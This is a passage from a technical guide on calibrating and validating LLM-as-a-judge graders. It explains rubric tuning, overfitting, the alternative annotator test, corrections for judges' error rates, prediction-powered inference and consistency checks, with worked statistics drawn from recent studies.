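The main disadvantage of a soft prompt is that nobody can read it. The larger Qwen model graded just as well when the researchers removed the written rubric, so the vectors alone were enough to set its standard. If a team changes its interpretation of "toxic", it can't just edit the rubric and has to collect new grades and train again. The researchers also did not try transferring soft prompts between models, so replacing the judge's model may mean starting over.

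Sometimes a team can leave the judge as it is and correct its scores. If a judge is always about one point too strict, a statistical model fitted to a few human grades can add that point back. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), such corrections consistently improved on the judges' raw scores, while adding examples to the prompt did poorly. But a correction based on scores alone can't separate a good output from a bad one if the judge gives both the same score.

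| Method | Human grades | Access to the judge | If the standard changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rewriting the instructions** | Usually hundreds | Its prompt | Edit the text |
| **Adding examples** | A few in the prompt, more for choosing and testing them | Its prompt | Replace the examples |
| **Correcting the scores** | Few | Its scores | Fit the correction again |
| **Training a soft prompt** | 9,615 replies in Janusko and colleagues' study | The model itself | Collect new grades and retrain |

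Most teams should probably start by fitting the judge's instructions, because they can use the best available models and see what the program has changed. Training a judge model makes more sense for a team with a stable grading standard, thousands of human grades and so many outputs to grade that a large commercial model would cost too much.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A program that compares only verdicts counts a judge as correct even if its reasoning is wrong. Suppose human graders fail a medical note because it contains the patient's surname, and the judge fails it because it mentions migraines. The verdicts match, but the judge will pass the next note with a surname if it doesn't mention migraines.

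*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix tried to prevent this. Its judges check short texts that tell viewers why they might like a film or show, for example because it resembles a holiday romance they have watched. The company started with about 900 texts graded by humans, who failed 54% of them and wrote down the reason for each failure.

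The researchers call their method Reasoning-Aligned Rubric Tuning. In each round, the judge grades the texts and explains its verdicts. When both judge and person have failed a text, a second language model compares their reasons. A third model then receives the wrong verdicts together with the right verdicts that had the wrong reason, and it revises the rubric. The program keeps the rubric with the highest score on a separate validation set. In the terms used for EvalGen, the score is

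score = 3C + (1 − F) + A

where C is coverage, F is the false failure rate, and A is the share of the bad texts that the judge fails for the same reason as the human grader. Coverage has three times the weight because a bad text that passes reaches viewers, while the system can rewrite a good text that fails.

In this invented example with 100 bad texts, the method prefers the rubric that catches slightly fewer of them:

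| | Bad texts failed | Failed for the right reason | False failure rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rubric A** | 80 | 60 | 10% | 2.40 + 0.90 + 0.60 = 3.90 |
| **Rubric B** | 78 | 74 | 10% | 2.34 + 0.90 + 0.74 = 3.98 |

The judge's reasons matter even more when another system acts on them. At Netflix, the model that wrote a rejected text receives the judge's reason as an instruction for its next attempt, so a wrong reason would make it change the wrong thing.

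Kong and colleagues compared their method with an otherwise identical program that used only wrong verdicts. They tested both on three criteria, using eight splits of the texts into training, validation and test sets. On one criterion, comparing reasons raised coverage more than using verdicts alone, but also made the judge reject more good texts. On another, the starting rubric was already nearly perfect, and the methods did equally well. On the third, every revision based on verdicts alone made the rubric worse, so the program kept the original, while the revisions that also used reasons improved coverage.

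This is good evidence that reasons help when a rubric has room for improvement, because the two programs differed in nothing else. It is harder to tell how good the final judges were, because the researchers report changes from the starting rubric but not the coverage each judge reached, and keep the criteria confidential. They also did not compare their method with GEPA, which can use graders' comments too.

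The method depends on the model that compares reasons. That model's verdicts matched trained raters' in 98.6% of 300 pairs, which is reassuring, although deciding whether two reasons agree is much easier than grading. The model is also from the same family as the judge, so the two may make some of the same mistakes.

### Finding out what people do before they grade

People can also study the judge's mistakes themselves, as Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) did in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*. The paper is about an AI facilitator for three-person online discussions, which can speak or stay silent at each point. The researchers needed a judge that could tell which of two possible reactions was better, and planned to use its verdicts to improve the facilitator.

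Their first judge had a kappa of only 0.29 with human graders. When they used it anyway, the facilitator learned to step in after a fixed number of turns, a rule no grader had asked for. A poor judge can add noise to the results, and a system that learns from its verdicts may also adopt its biases as rules.

The researchers had 20 people each grade ten of 50 points in the discussions, so that every point received four votes. A reaction won if at least three people preferred it, and an even split counted as a tie. In reviewing the disagreements between the judge and the graders, the researchers noticed that people first worked out how the discussion was going. An invitation to speak may help when a discussion has stalled but interrupt one that is going well.

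They made this step explicit in the rubric. Before the judge looks at the two reactions, it now has to assign the discussion to one of six states, such as "productive", "confused" or "stalled", and quote evidence for its choice. They also capped scores for certain faults. For example, a reaction that misdescribes the discussion can get at most 2 out of 5 for content. With the new rubric, kappa was 0.70 and raw agreement was 80%.

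However, those figures come from the same 50 points whose disagreements had guided the revision, and the researchers describe no test on other points. The judge matched people on every point where at least three of them had agreed, so all ten of its misses were on points without a clear majority. This result could come from a very good rubric or from one that fits these 50 points particularly well. The kappa on new discussions is probably lower than 0.70, by an unknown amount. It is also unclear how much the six states and the limits each contributed, since the researchers introduced them together.

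The facilitator's later performance gives some indirect evidence about the judge. The judge preferred the improved facilitator to earlier, handwritten versions at 61.4% of 736 points, counting ties as half. The 462 new people who took part in discussions with it reported less friction than participants in the earlier study (1.42 compared with 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 5). But they rated the facilitator's contribution to productivity 0.30 points lower, probably partly because their expectations were lower. The judge apparently captured part of what people want from a facilitator, but its preference did not guarantee better ratings from participants.

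The idea behind the revision is useful even without a reliable figure. A team can ask its graders what they look at before reaching a verdict, then have the judge look at the same things before giving its own.

### What overfitting looks like

A prompt overfits when it matches the grades used to develop it better than it matches new grades. This can happen even if every instruction in it looks sensible, because the program tries many prompts and keeps the one that best matches the development grades, and that match may be partly due to chance.

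Suppose that a program tries 15 prompts, and each of them gives the right verdict on 80% of all outputs. None is better than another. On a small set of graded outputs, some will still score higher than 80% by chance, and the program will pick the one that scores highest. If the prompts make their mistakes independently, the winner's average score depends on the number of graded outputs as follows:

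| Graded outputs | Winner's score on them | Winner's score on new outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 94% | 80% |
| 200 | 85% | 80% |
| 2,000 | 82% | 80% |

With 20 outputs, the search seems to raise agreement by 14 percentage points without any real improvement. In practice, different prompts often lead to the same mistakes, so luck usually has a smaller effect than in the table. But a model that sees the mistakes can write rules to fit them. If the two bad notes that the judge missed both mention migraines, the model may tell the judge to fail notes about migraines, which would correct both verdicts but cause new errors later.

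In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers graded 540 texts by how faithfully they reproduced their source data. They then revised their judge's prompt repeatedly, testing it with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek reached a weighted kappa of 0.56 on these texts, but only 0.35 on 108 texts that the researchers had set aside. Weighted kappa counts large differences more than small ones. Claude Opus 5, which they had not used to revise the prompt, scored 0.71 on both sets, so the new texts were not simply harder to grade. DeepSeek's drop was most likely due to overfitting, even with so many graded texts.

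Small test sets create a different problem. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a judge whose average agreement on ten answers rose from 0.80 to 0.86 after it received examples from 20 other graded answers. The researchers were right to test it on separate answers, but with only ten, one or two unusual answers could produce or hide such a gain.

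GEPA uses its comparison group to choose the winner, so the winner's score on that group is too high for the same reason as in the table. A team needs another held-out set that the search never uses.

### Clarifying a rubric without human grades

Human grades are expensive, so some teams want to improve a rubric without them. If several judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear, and a language model could rewrite it until they agree.

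Better prompts can make judges agree with each other. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini had a kappa of 0 under the starting prompt because the smaller model gave every case the same verdict. After GEPA rewrote the prompt, their kappa was 0.75, and GPT-5 and o3 reached 0.95. But these figures measure only agreement between models, which could all be wrong in the same way.

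In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether judges that agree more with one another also agree more with people. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before the main experiment. The judges were three Claude models and two small models from OpenAI and Google, and they graded news summaries, medical conversations and replies in everyday dialogues. People had already graded all of this material, but the procedure for improving the rubrics did not use their grades.

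The researchers divided the rubrics into 75 short clauses and found the ones on which the judges disagreed most often. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote 23 of these clauses, using the cases on which the judges had disagreed and the reasons they had given. Some clauses also received examples. As a control, it rewrote 23 other clauses, chosen at random, in the same way. The experiment took 129,770 requests to the judges.

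| | Original rubric | Contested clauses rewritten | Random clauses rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Summaries: judges with one another** | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 |
| **Summaries: judges with people** | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| **Medical: judges with one another** | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 |
| **Medical: judges with people** | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| **Dialogues: judges with one another** | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 |
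| **Dialogues: judges with people** | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among the judges. Agreement with people is for the five judges combined and uses a different measure for each kind of text, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

For the summaries, rewriting the contested clauses clearly made the judges agree more with one another. Rewriting random clauses did not, so the clauses they disagreed on were the right ones to rewrite. But agreement with people did not improve. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small gain or a small loss is possible. For the medical conversations and the dialogues, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

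This is probably because the model had no information about which reading people intended. Given the hashtag rule from the tweet study, a language model could pick either reading and make all five judges apply it, but that would only help the participant who intended that reading.

Claude Opus 5.5 both edited the instructions and served as one of the judges, so its wording may have suited the Claude judges especially well. The rewritten clauses affected only 15% of the medical cases, and the model rewrote each clause only once. Several rounds of rewriting might work better, but the model would still lack information about what people meant.

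Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, where 42 judges graded texts in eight languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% to 66% as much as people agreed with one another. On the one criterion with a verifiable answer, most of this gap disappeared. Combining several judges did not help with the subjective criteria, because the combined score reflected what the judges had in common.

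Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreements to find unclear clauses, and a small number of human grades or the original grading instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. This can be quick for a team with its own product, because the person responsible can read the few outputs on which the judges disagree and write down which interpretation is correct, instead of grading another hundred random outputs.

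## Comparing the judge with human grades it has not seen

A judge's instructions can overfit the grades that shaped them, so a team has to test the judge on a held-out set of outputs that people have graded but nobody has used to write, choose or revise the instructions.

### Setting up the test

The team should draw the held-out outputs at random from the kind of outputs the judge will grade later, and set them aside before anyone starts work on the judge. Outputs with a common source, such as three summaries of the same phone call, should stay on the same side of the split.

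Before the test, the team freezes everything that could change a verdict: the wording of the criteria, the judge's instructions and examples, and the exact model version. The human grades must follow the same version of the criteria, so any regrading after the criteria change must include the held-out outputs. The graders must not see the judge's verdicts.

Some of the human grades will turn out to be wrong, but rechecking only the outputs on which people and the judge disagree can only raise agreement. If graders switched to the judge's grade in 34% of these cases, as the MT-Bench labelers were willing to do, 26 disagreements among 200 outputs would shrink to about 17, and agreement would rise from 87% to about 91% without any change in the judge. It is fairer to mix the disagreements with some of the agreements, have people regrade all of them without knowing which are which, and scale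 up the changes among the sampled agreements to all the agreements.

Teams can also use up a held-out set. Once they have revised the judge's instructions to fix mistakes they found in that set, they need fresh outputs to test the new version.

### What 200 outputs can show

Suppose that a team tests its judge on 200 held-out medical notes, and people call 60 of them bad:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
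|---|---|---|
| **People call it good** | 126 | 14 |
| **People call it bad** | 12 | 48 |

Raw agreement is 87% and kappa is 0.69. Coverage is 48/60 = 0.80, and the false failure rate is 14/140 = 0.10.

Another 200 notes would give somewhat different figures. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. For a share p measured on n outputs, the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, is

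(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. It runs from 0.68 to 0.88 for coverage and from 0.06 to 0.16 for the false failure rate. The judge may therefore miss anything from an eighth to a third of the bad notes.

Only the bad notes count toward coverage, so their number determines how precise the figure is. For a judge that catches 80% of them, the intervals are:

| Bad outputs in the held-out set | 95% interval for coverage |
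|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49–0.94 |
| 30 | 0.63–0.90 |
| 60 | 0.68–0.88 |
| 240 | 0.74–0.85 |

If only 5% of the notes were bad, the team would have to grade about 1,200 random notes to find 60 bad ones.

The overall figure can also hide a criterion that the judge applies badly. Suppose that 30 of the 60 bad notes contain personal information, 20 give a wrong dose and 10 leave out a symptom, and that the judge catches 28, 17 and 3 of these, respectively. Its coverage for missing symptoms is 0.30, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.60. Ten notes are therefore enough to show that coverage for this criterion is well below the overall 0.80, but too few to estimate it precisely.

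Few researchers report this kind of uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks. Only 16% of those articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### How well another person would have done

Whether a kappa of 0.69 is good depends on how closely people agree with one another. Suppose a colleague grades the same 200 notes, rejecting 50 of the 60 that the first person called bad and 12 of the 140 that the first person called good. The colleague's kappa with the first person is 0.74. The judge disagrees with the first person on 26 notes and the colleague does so on 22, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If one person alone sets the standard, that person can regrade some notes a few weeks later, because a judge can hardly be expected to match someone's grades more closely than they match their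 own.

Comparing a judge with a human grader is fair only if both are measured against the same reference. An average of several people's grades is easier to match than one person's, because individual quirks partly cancel out. Mukherjee and colleagues found that, on one criterion, the scores of five judges had an average correlation of 0.52 with the mean of three people's ratings, which looks better than the 0.47 between two people. When the judges were also compared with one person at a time, the correlation was only 0.42.

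### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a statistical test of whether a judge can stand in for a human grader. At least three people and the judge grade the same outputs, usually 50 to 100. The test then works like this:

1. Set one person's grades aside. For each output, calculate how well the judge's grade matches the remaining people's grades, and how well the absent person's grade matches them.
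2. Calculate the share of outputs on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the absent person does, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count toward both shares.
3. Use a t-test to check whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus a margin, ε (epsilon), which allows for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained graders and 0.1 for crowd workers.
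4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests at once.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Imagine three experts and 100 outputs. With the first expert's grades set aside, the judge matches the other two better on 12 outputs, the expert matches them better on 18, and they tie on 70. The shares are 82% for the judge and 88% for the expert. The judge is 6 points behind, but with a margin of 0.2 the test statistic is

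t = (0.06 − 0.20) / (0.547 / √100) = −2.56

where 0.547 is the standard deviation of the differences between the two. This is low enough for the judge to win. With a margin of 0.1, t is only −0.73 and the judge does not win.

A judge can therefore pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it would replace. A team should choose the margin before it sees any results. The suggested margins are larger when human grades cost more, so the test is most lenient when the judge would replace experts. But teams often hire experts because mistakes are serious. In that case, it makes more sense to use a smaller margin or require the judge to win against more than half of the experts.

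### Grading emotional support for queer teenagers

One of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues used resembles a real grading project. Four experts graded the emotional support that language models gave to queer teenagers, and any two of them agreed in 69% of cases. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority in 63% of cases and won against three of the four, so it passed. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the majority in 47% of cases and won against none.

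All six judges passed on only one of the ten aspects that the experts graded, sensitivity. On five others, only one or two judges passed, and on the remaining four, none did. The judges often failed where the experts had to understand a teenager's situation, for example to decide whether a reply was complete. A team that looked only at GPT-4o's overall pass would have used it to grade several aspects that it could not grade well.

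The pass also depended on the sample and the margin. When Calderon and colleagues repeatedly drew three experts and 100 replies, GPT-4o won against only 55% of the experts on average. With a margin of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the best judge for this dataset failed no matter how many replies they used.

### A newer version of the test

The original test needs the same people to grade all the outputs, which is hard to arrange when many people each grade a few. *AltRA-Test* removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of outputs with three human grades each, replaces one of the three with the judge's grade, and compares agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, before and after the replacement. By default, agreement may fall by up to 10% of the disagreement among people. If people's alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, and alpha may fall by 0.04. The judge passes if the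 drop stays within this limit in at least 95% of the draws.

Eighteen models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset with a standard prompt that asked for reasoning before the verdict. They passed in 95 with the best of up to five prompting methods, though this figure is slightly inflated because each judge had several attempts at the same test. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets.

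Every judge passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on persuasiveness, where replacing one person with even the best judge cut alpha from 0.31 to 0.18. Judges that passed with 300 items needed only about 110 on average to pass, so the test is practical for most teams.

Grading rarely has a known right answer, so it is hard to check whether the test's results are right. The researchers could check this on a set of photographs that people had sorted into ten categories, because the correct categories were known. People were right 94% of the time on average. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the other 36 did. This is reassuring, but sorting photographs is much less open to interpretation than deciding whether a reply is supportive.

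Both versions of the test measure a judge against the particular people who graded. If those people barely agree, even random verdicts can pass, so the researchers advise using the newer test only where alpha is at least 0.2. A judge that follows the majority can also pass while ignoring a minority with a different standard, and neither version can detect a mistake that the judge shares with the graders. Where several grades are reasonable, comparing response sets, as Guerdan and colleagues recommend, is more informative.

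### Why agreement among judges is not enough

Asking several models to grade the same outputs is much cheaper than asking several people, but as Han and Kim's experiment with rewritten rubrics showed, judges can agree more with one another without agreeing more with people. Mukherjee and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people had rated each answer, and five models, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1, scored them too. The table gives the average correlations:

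| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acceptable language** | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| **Hallucinations** | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| **Task quality** | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

The judges appear to do as well as a human panel in the first two columns of figures, but not in the last. In that column, they come closest to the human level on task quality, which covers constraints that a grader can verify.

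Averaging the judges' scores removes only the errors that they do not share. The researchers report their results as angles, which convert to the following approximate correlations with the mean of two people's ratings:

| Criterion | One judge | Five judges averaged | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acceptable language** | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| **Hallucinations** | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| **Task quality** | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

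Five judges together did better than one on all three criteria. They also did better than a person on task quality, but not on acceptable language or hallucinations. Because the gains shrank as judges were added, Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that no number of similar judges would match a person on those two. Their estimate is convincing for acceptable language, where the limit would be about 0.40. For hallucinations, the limit would be about 0.43, so close to a person's 0.44 that the difference hardly matters.

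The study covers 42 judges, but these comparisons with people use only five of them. Most of the others graded medical advice. When choosing the better of two answers, those judges had an average kappa of 0.45 with each other and only 0.13 with people. That dataset merges the human raters' grades into one set, so nobody can tell how much of the low agreement with people comes from disagreement among the raters themselves.

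The study also can't show why the judges share a standard that differs from people's. Overlapping training data is a plausible reason. The judges that agreed most closely came from different companies, so choosing judges from several companies does not guarantee independent grades. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest reporting all three kinds of agreement together, which requires at least two people to grade some of the outputs.

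### Estimating how many outputs are bad

Teams often use a judge to estimate a rate, such as the share of this month's notes that are bad. The share that the judge fails is not a good estimate, because it also reflects the judge's errors. If θ is the true share of bad outputs, C is coverage and F is the false failure rate, the judge fails a share

p = Cθ + F(1 − θ)

The judge in the example has C = 0.80 and F = 0.10. If 5% of the notes were bad, it would fail 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 13.5% of them, nearly three times the true share. If 60% were bad, it would fail 52%, which is too few.

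These errors can also put models in the wrong order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes an extreme case in which a judge marks true-or-false answers by comparing them with its own. Suppose every model tested knows everything the judge knows and more. The judge marks a model wrong whenever the model is right and the judge is wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score.

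High agreement does not rule out such problems. A judge that agrees with people on 87% of outputs can overstate one model's score by 13 points and understate another's by the same amount. In the worst case, it could rank two models in the wrong order even when their human-graded scores differ by almost 26 points.

If a team knows C and F, it can solve the equation for the true share:

θ = (p − F) / (C − F)

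Suppose that the judge fails 24% of 1,000 new notes. The corrected estimate is (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 20%. Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges and add a confidence interval. Apart from small adjustments for small samples, the variance of the estimate is

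[p(1 − p)/n + θ²C(1 − C)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²F(1 − F)/m₂] / (C − F)²

where n is the number of new outputs, and m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of bad and good outputs in the held-out set. For the 1,000 new notes, the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 27%. Letting the judge grade a million more would narrow it only to about 13% to 26%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human grades. More than half comes from the false failure rate alone. Most new notes are good, so a small error in that rate affects many of them.

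Lee and colleagues checked their interval in simulations with 1,000 new outputs and 200 human grades. The interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the usual interval around the uncorrected rate almost never did. They also used GPT-4.1 mini to estimate how often six chatbots won comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. Those intervals were reliable but 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to distinguish chatbots of similar quality.

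### When the correction breaks

The formula divides by C − F, so it becomes unstable when a judge fails bad outputs only slightly more often than good ones. With a coverage of 0.30 and a false failure rate of 0.20, a one-point error in the judge's failure rate moves the estimate by ten points. The formula can also give an impossible result, such as −3% if the judge in the example failed only 8% of the new notes. That could happen by chance when very few notes are bad, but it could also mean that the false failure rate is no longer 0.10.

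An estimate can also look reasonable but be wrong, because the correction assumes that C and F are the same for the new outputs as for the held-out ones. Suppose the team switches to a model whose mistakes are harder to spot, so coverage falls to 0.60. If 20% of the new model's notes are bad, the judge fails 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 20% of the notes, but the formula estimates that only 14% are bad. The team would think the new model is better than the old one, although both produce the same share of bad notes.

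Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this with the models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Both answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was right more often by 4.8 percentage points. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, for which C − F was only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. The estimates of Gemma's lead were:

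| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge's verdicts without correction** | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| **Correction with the same error rates for both models** | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| **Correction with separate error rates** | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| **PPI++, with human grades for both models** | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models made the result worse than no correction, and the interval did not reveal the problem. Using separate error rates avoided the false conclusion, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Only PPI++, a version of a method described below, showed that Gemma was ahead, and it overstated the lead.

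Fiedler recommends measuring C − F separately for each model before reusing any error rates, and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. This would have given ample warning for biology but would not have been enough for math questions. There, the measured difference was compatible with zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically equal.

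Error rates can also vary within one model's outputs. A judge may grade short notes well and long notes badly, so its overall error rates change when the length of the notes changes. To allow for this, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the errors separately for different groups of outputs, but each group then needs enough human grades of its own.

### Prediction-powered inference

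A team that can grade a few outputs from every new batch doesn't have to assume that the judge's error rates stay the same. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general method for combining a small number of reliable measurements with many predictions from a machine-learning system. It gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about how the system works. For a judge, the estimate is

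θ = h + λ(p − s)

h is the share of a random sample from the batch that people grade as bad, s is the share of the same sample that the judge fails, and p is the share of the remaining outputs that the judge fails. In the original method, the weight λ (lambda) is 1.

Suppose the 200 notes are a random sample from a batch of several thousand, and the judge fails 29% of the others. People failed 30% of the sample and the judge failed 31%. The estimated share of the batch that people would fail is 0.30 + (0.29 − 0.31) = 0.28, or 28%. The method measures how much the judge's fail rate differs from people's on the sample, then subtracts that difference from the judge's fail rate on the rest.

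The original method can give wider intervals than the human grades alone when the judge is inaccurate. *PPI++* (2023) therefore chooses λ according to how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human grades. For a useless judge, λ is near 0, which leaves almost only the human result. For the judge in the example, λ is about 0.69 and the estimate is 29%.

However, the human grades must come from the same batch. The judge failed 24% of the later notes. If the team reused its 200 old grades for them, the original method would put the share of bad notes at 23% and PPI++ at about 25%, but the correct figure is 20% if the judge's error rates have not changed. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer the correction with C and F, which still works when the share of bad outputs changes. Fiedler prefers PPI++ because error rates can differ between models.

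Old grades are good enough for tracking one product whose outputs change little in kind. Grading a new random sample from each model or version is safer for comparing two models or after a major change to the product.

### How much human grading a judge can save

If judge verdicts are nearly free, it seems that a few human grades and a million verdicts should give a very precise estimate. Dorner and colleagues proved that this is not so. They considered all methods that give unbiased estimates from a random sample of human grades and any number of pass-or-fail verdicts, without using other information about the outputs. Even the best of them can multiply the value of the human grades by at most

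1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human grades. The judge's verdicts can reduce only the part of the uncertainty that they share with the human grades. More verdicts do nothing for the rest.

For the 200 notes, ρ² is 0.48 and the limit is 1.9. With unlimited verdicts, 200 human grades give the same precision as about 385 human grades alone. The margin of error for the share of bad notes falls from 6.4 to 4.6 percentage points.

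Dorner and colleagues also proved that the factor can't exceed 2 if the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the model under test gives good outputs. They had in mind the newest models, which are often better at a task than the judge. But many ordinary products meet the condition too, because most of their outputs are good. If only 5% of the notes were bad, the same judge would agree with people on 89.5% of them, less than the 95% that are good. The factor would be about 1.25, so 200 human grades would be worth only 250.

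The agreement rate alone is a poor guide to how much human grading a judge can save. Suppose people pass 90% of outputs and a judge also passes 90%, but at random. The judge agrees with people 82% of the time, and its pass rate matches theirs. Yet its verdicts save no human grading, because checking that the rates match requires people to grade enough outputs to measure their own rate directly.

In experiments with multiple-choice questions and MT-Bench, the factor stayed below 2 except when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probability for an answer instead of a plain verdict raised the factor somewhat, to slightly above 2 in one more case. Judges have improved since then, but so have the models they grade, and the proof depends only on how good the judge is relative to the model it grades.

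A judge can reduce the need for human grades further when grading is much easier than the task itself. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the upper limit rises from 2 to 4. A judge with a coverage of 0.95 and a false failure rate of 0.05 would make the 200 human grades as informative as more than 900.

The correction with C and F can be less precise than grading without the judge. If people graded 200 of the new notes directly and found 40 bad ones, the interval would run from 15% to 26%, compared with 12% to 27% from the judge's verdicts on 1,000 notes and the 200 old grades. Lee and colleagues found that a judge that is equally good at recognizing good and bad outputs must get more than about 85% of each right before the correction can beat direct human grading with the same number of grades. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena did well enough,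 although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons between chatbots, GPT-4.1 mini did. This comparison leaves out that a team using the judge can reuse the same 200 grades next month, as long as the error rates hold, while direct grading needs new grades each time.

### Deciding what the judge may do

The same test result can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. Of 1,000 new notes with 200 bad ones, the judge in the example would on average divide them like this:

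| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Good notes** | 720 | 80 |
| **Bad notes** | 40 | 160 |

If the judge is the last check before the notes go out, 40 bad ones get through. That may be tolerable for clumsy wording but not for a wrong dose, so the team should look at the coverage for each criterion before deciding whether to use the judge this way. If people instead review every note that the judge marks as a fail, they read 240 notes instead of 1,000 and find 160 of the 200 bad ones. For this use, a high false failure rate only gives the reviewers more notes to read.

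A team that wants to track quality from month to month needs a precise estimate more than a correct verdict on each note. With an interval from 12% to 27%, it could detect a jump from 20% to 40%, but not an improvement from 20% to 18%. A team that wants to replace one of several graders can use the alternative annotator test, preferably on each criterion.

Whatever the judge is used for, the team should set the minimum before seeing the results and compare it with the worse end of the interval. If the judge must catch at least 75% of the bad notes, a measured coverage of 0.80 is not enough when the interval starts at 0.68. The team then has to grade more bad notes, improve the judge, or give it a task in which missing a third of the bad notes would do little harm.

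## Checking that the judge applies the written criteria

A judge can agree closely with people on a held-out set without following the rubric. Suppose a medical note passes if it lists every symptom the patient mentioned. Of 100 held-out notes, 50 are complete, and 45 of those are longer than 150 words. Of the 50 incomplete notes, 5 are longer than 150 words. A judge that passed every note over 150 words and failed the rest would agree with people on 90 of the 100 notes and have a kappa of 0.80. If the team then switched to a model that always writes more than 150 words, the judge would pass every note, and the share of incomplete notes it fails would drop from 90% to 0%.

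Real judges usually depart from the rubric in less obvious ways. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples of judges that overlooked a stated requirement or added one of their own. Claude Opus 4.7 marked an answer as failing a criterion it met, because the answer described a software filter without calling it a necessary safeguard. Another judge rewarded an answer for being in English, like the user's prompt, although the rubric set a different standard.

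The judge's explanations reveal some of these errors. A team can also look for them by changing one thing at a time:

| Check | What changes | What stays the same | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reversal** | The criterion becomes its negation | The output | The verdict stays the same |
| **Repetition** | Nothing | Everything | The verdict changes |
| **Rewording** | The wording of the rubric | Its meaning and the output | More verdicts change than on repetition |
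| **Scale** | The number attached to each description | The descriptions and the output | Converted scores differ more than on repetition |
| **Order** | Which of two answers comes first | Both answers | The preferred answer changes more often than on repetition |
| **Length** | Padding that adds no information | The content | More verdicts change than on repetition |
| **Source** | Which model wrote the answer | The criterion and the correct verdict | The judge excuses more faults in its own model's answers |

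Most of these checks compare the judge's verdicts with one another, so they need few new human grades. They still need enough outputs to estimate how often verdicts change. If 5 of 100 verdicts change, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

### Reversing a criterion

A judge that applies the written criteria should reverse its verdict when a criterion is reversed. For example, a note that passes "contains no personal information" should fail "contains personal information". Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of medical chats with criteria written by clinicians. Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers, Mistral 7B wrote the reversed criteria, and Qwen 2.5 7B judged each answer against both versions. The judge reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2%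 of Llama's.

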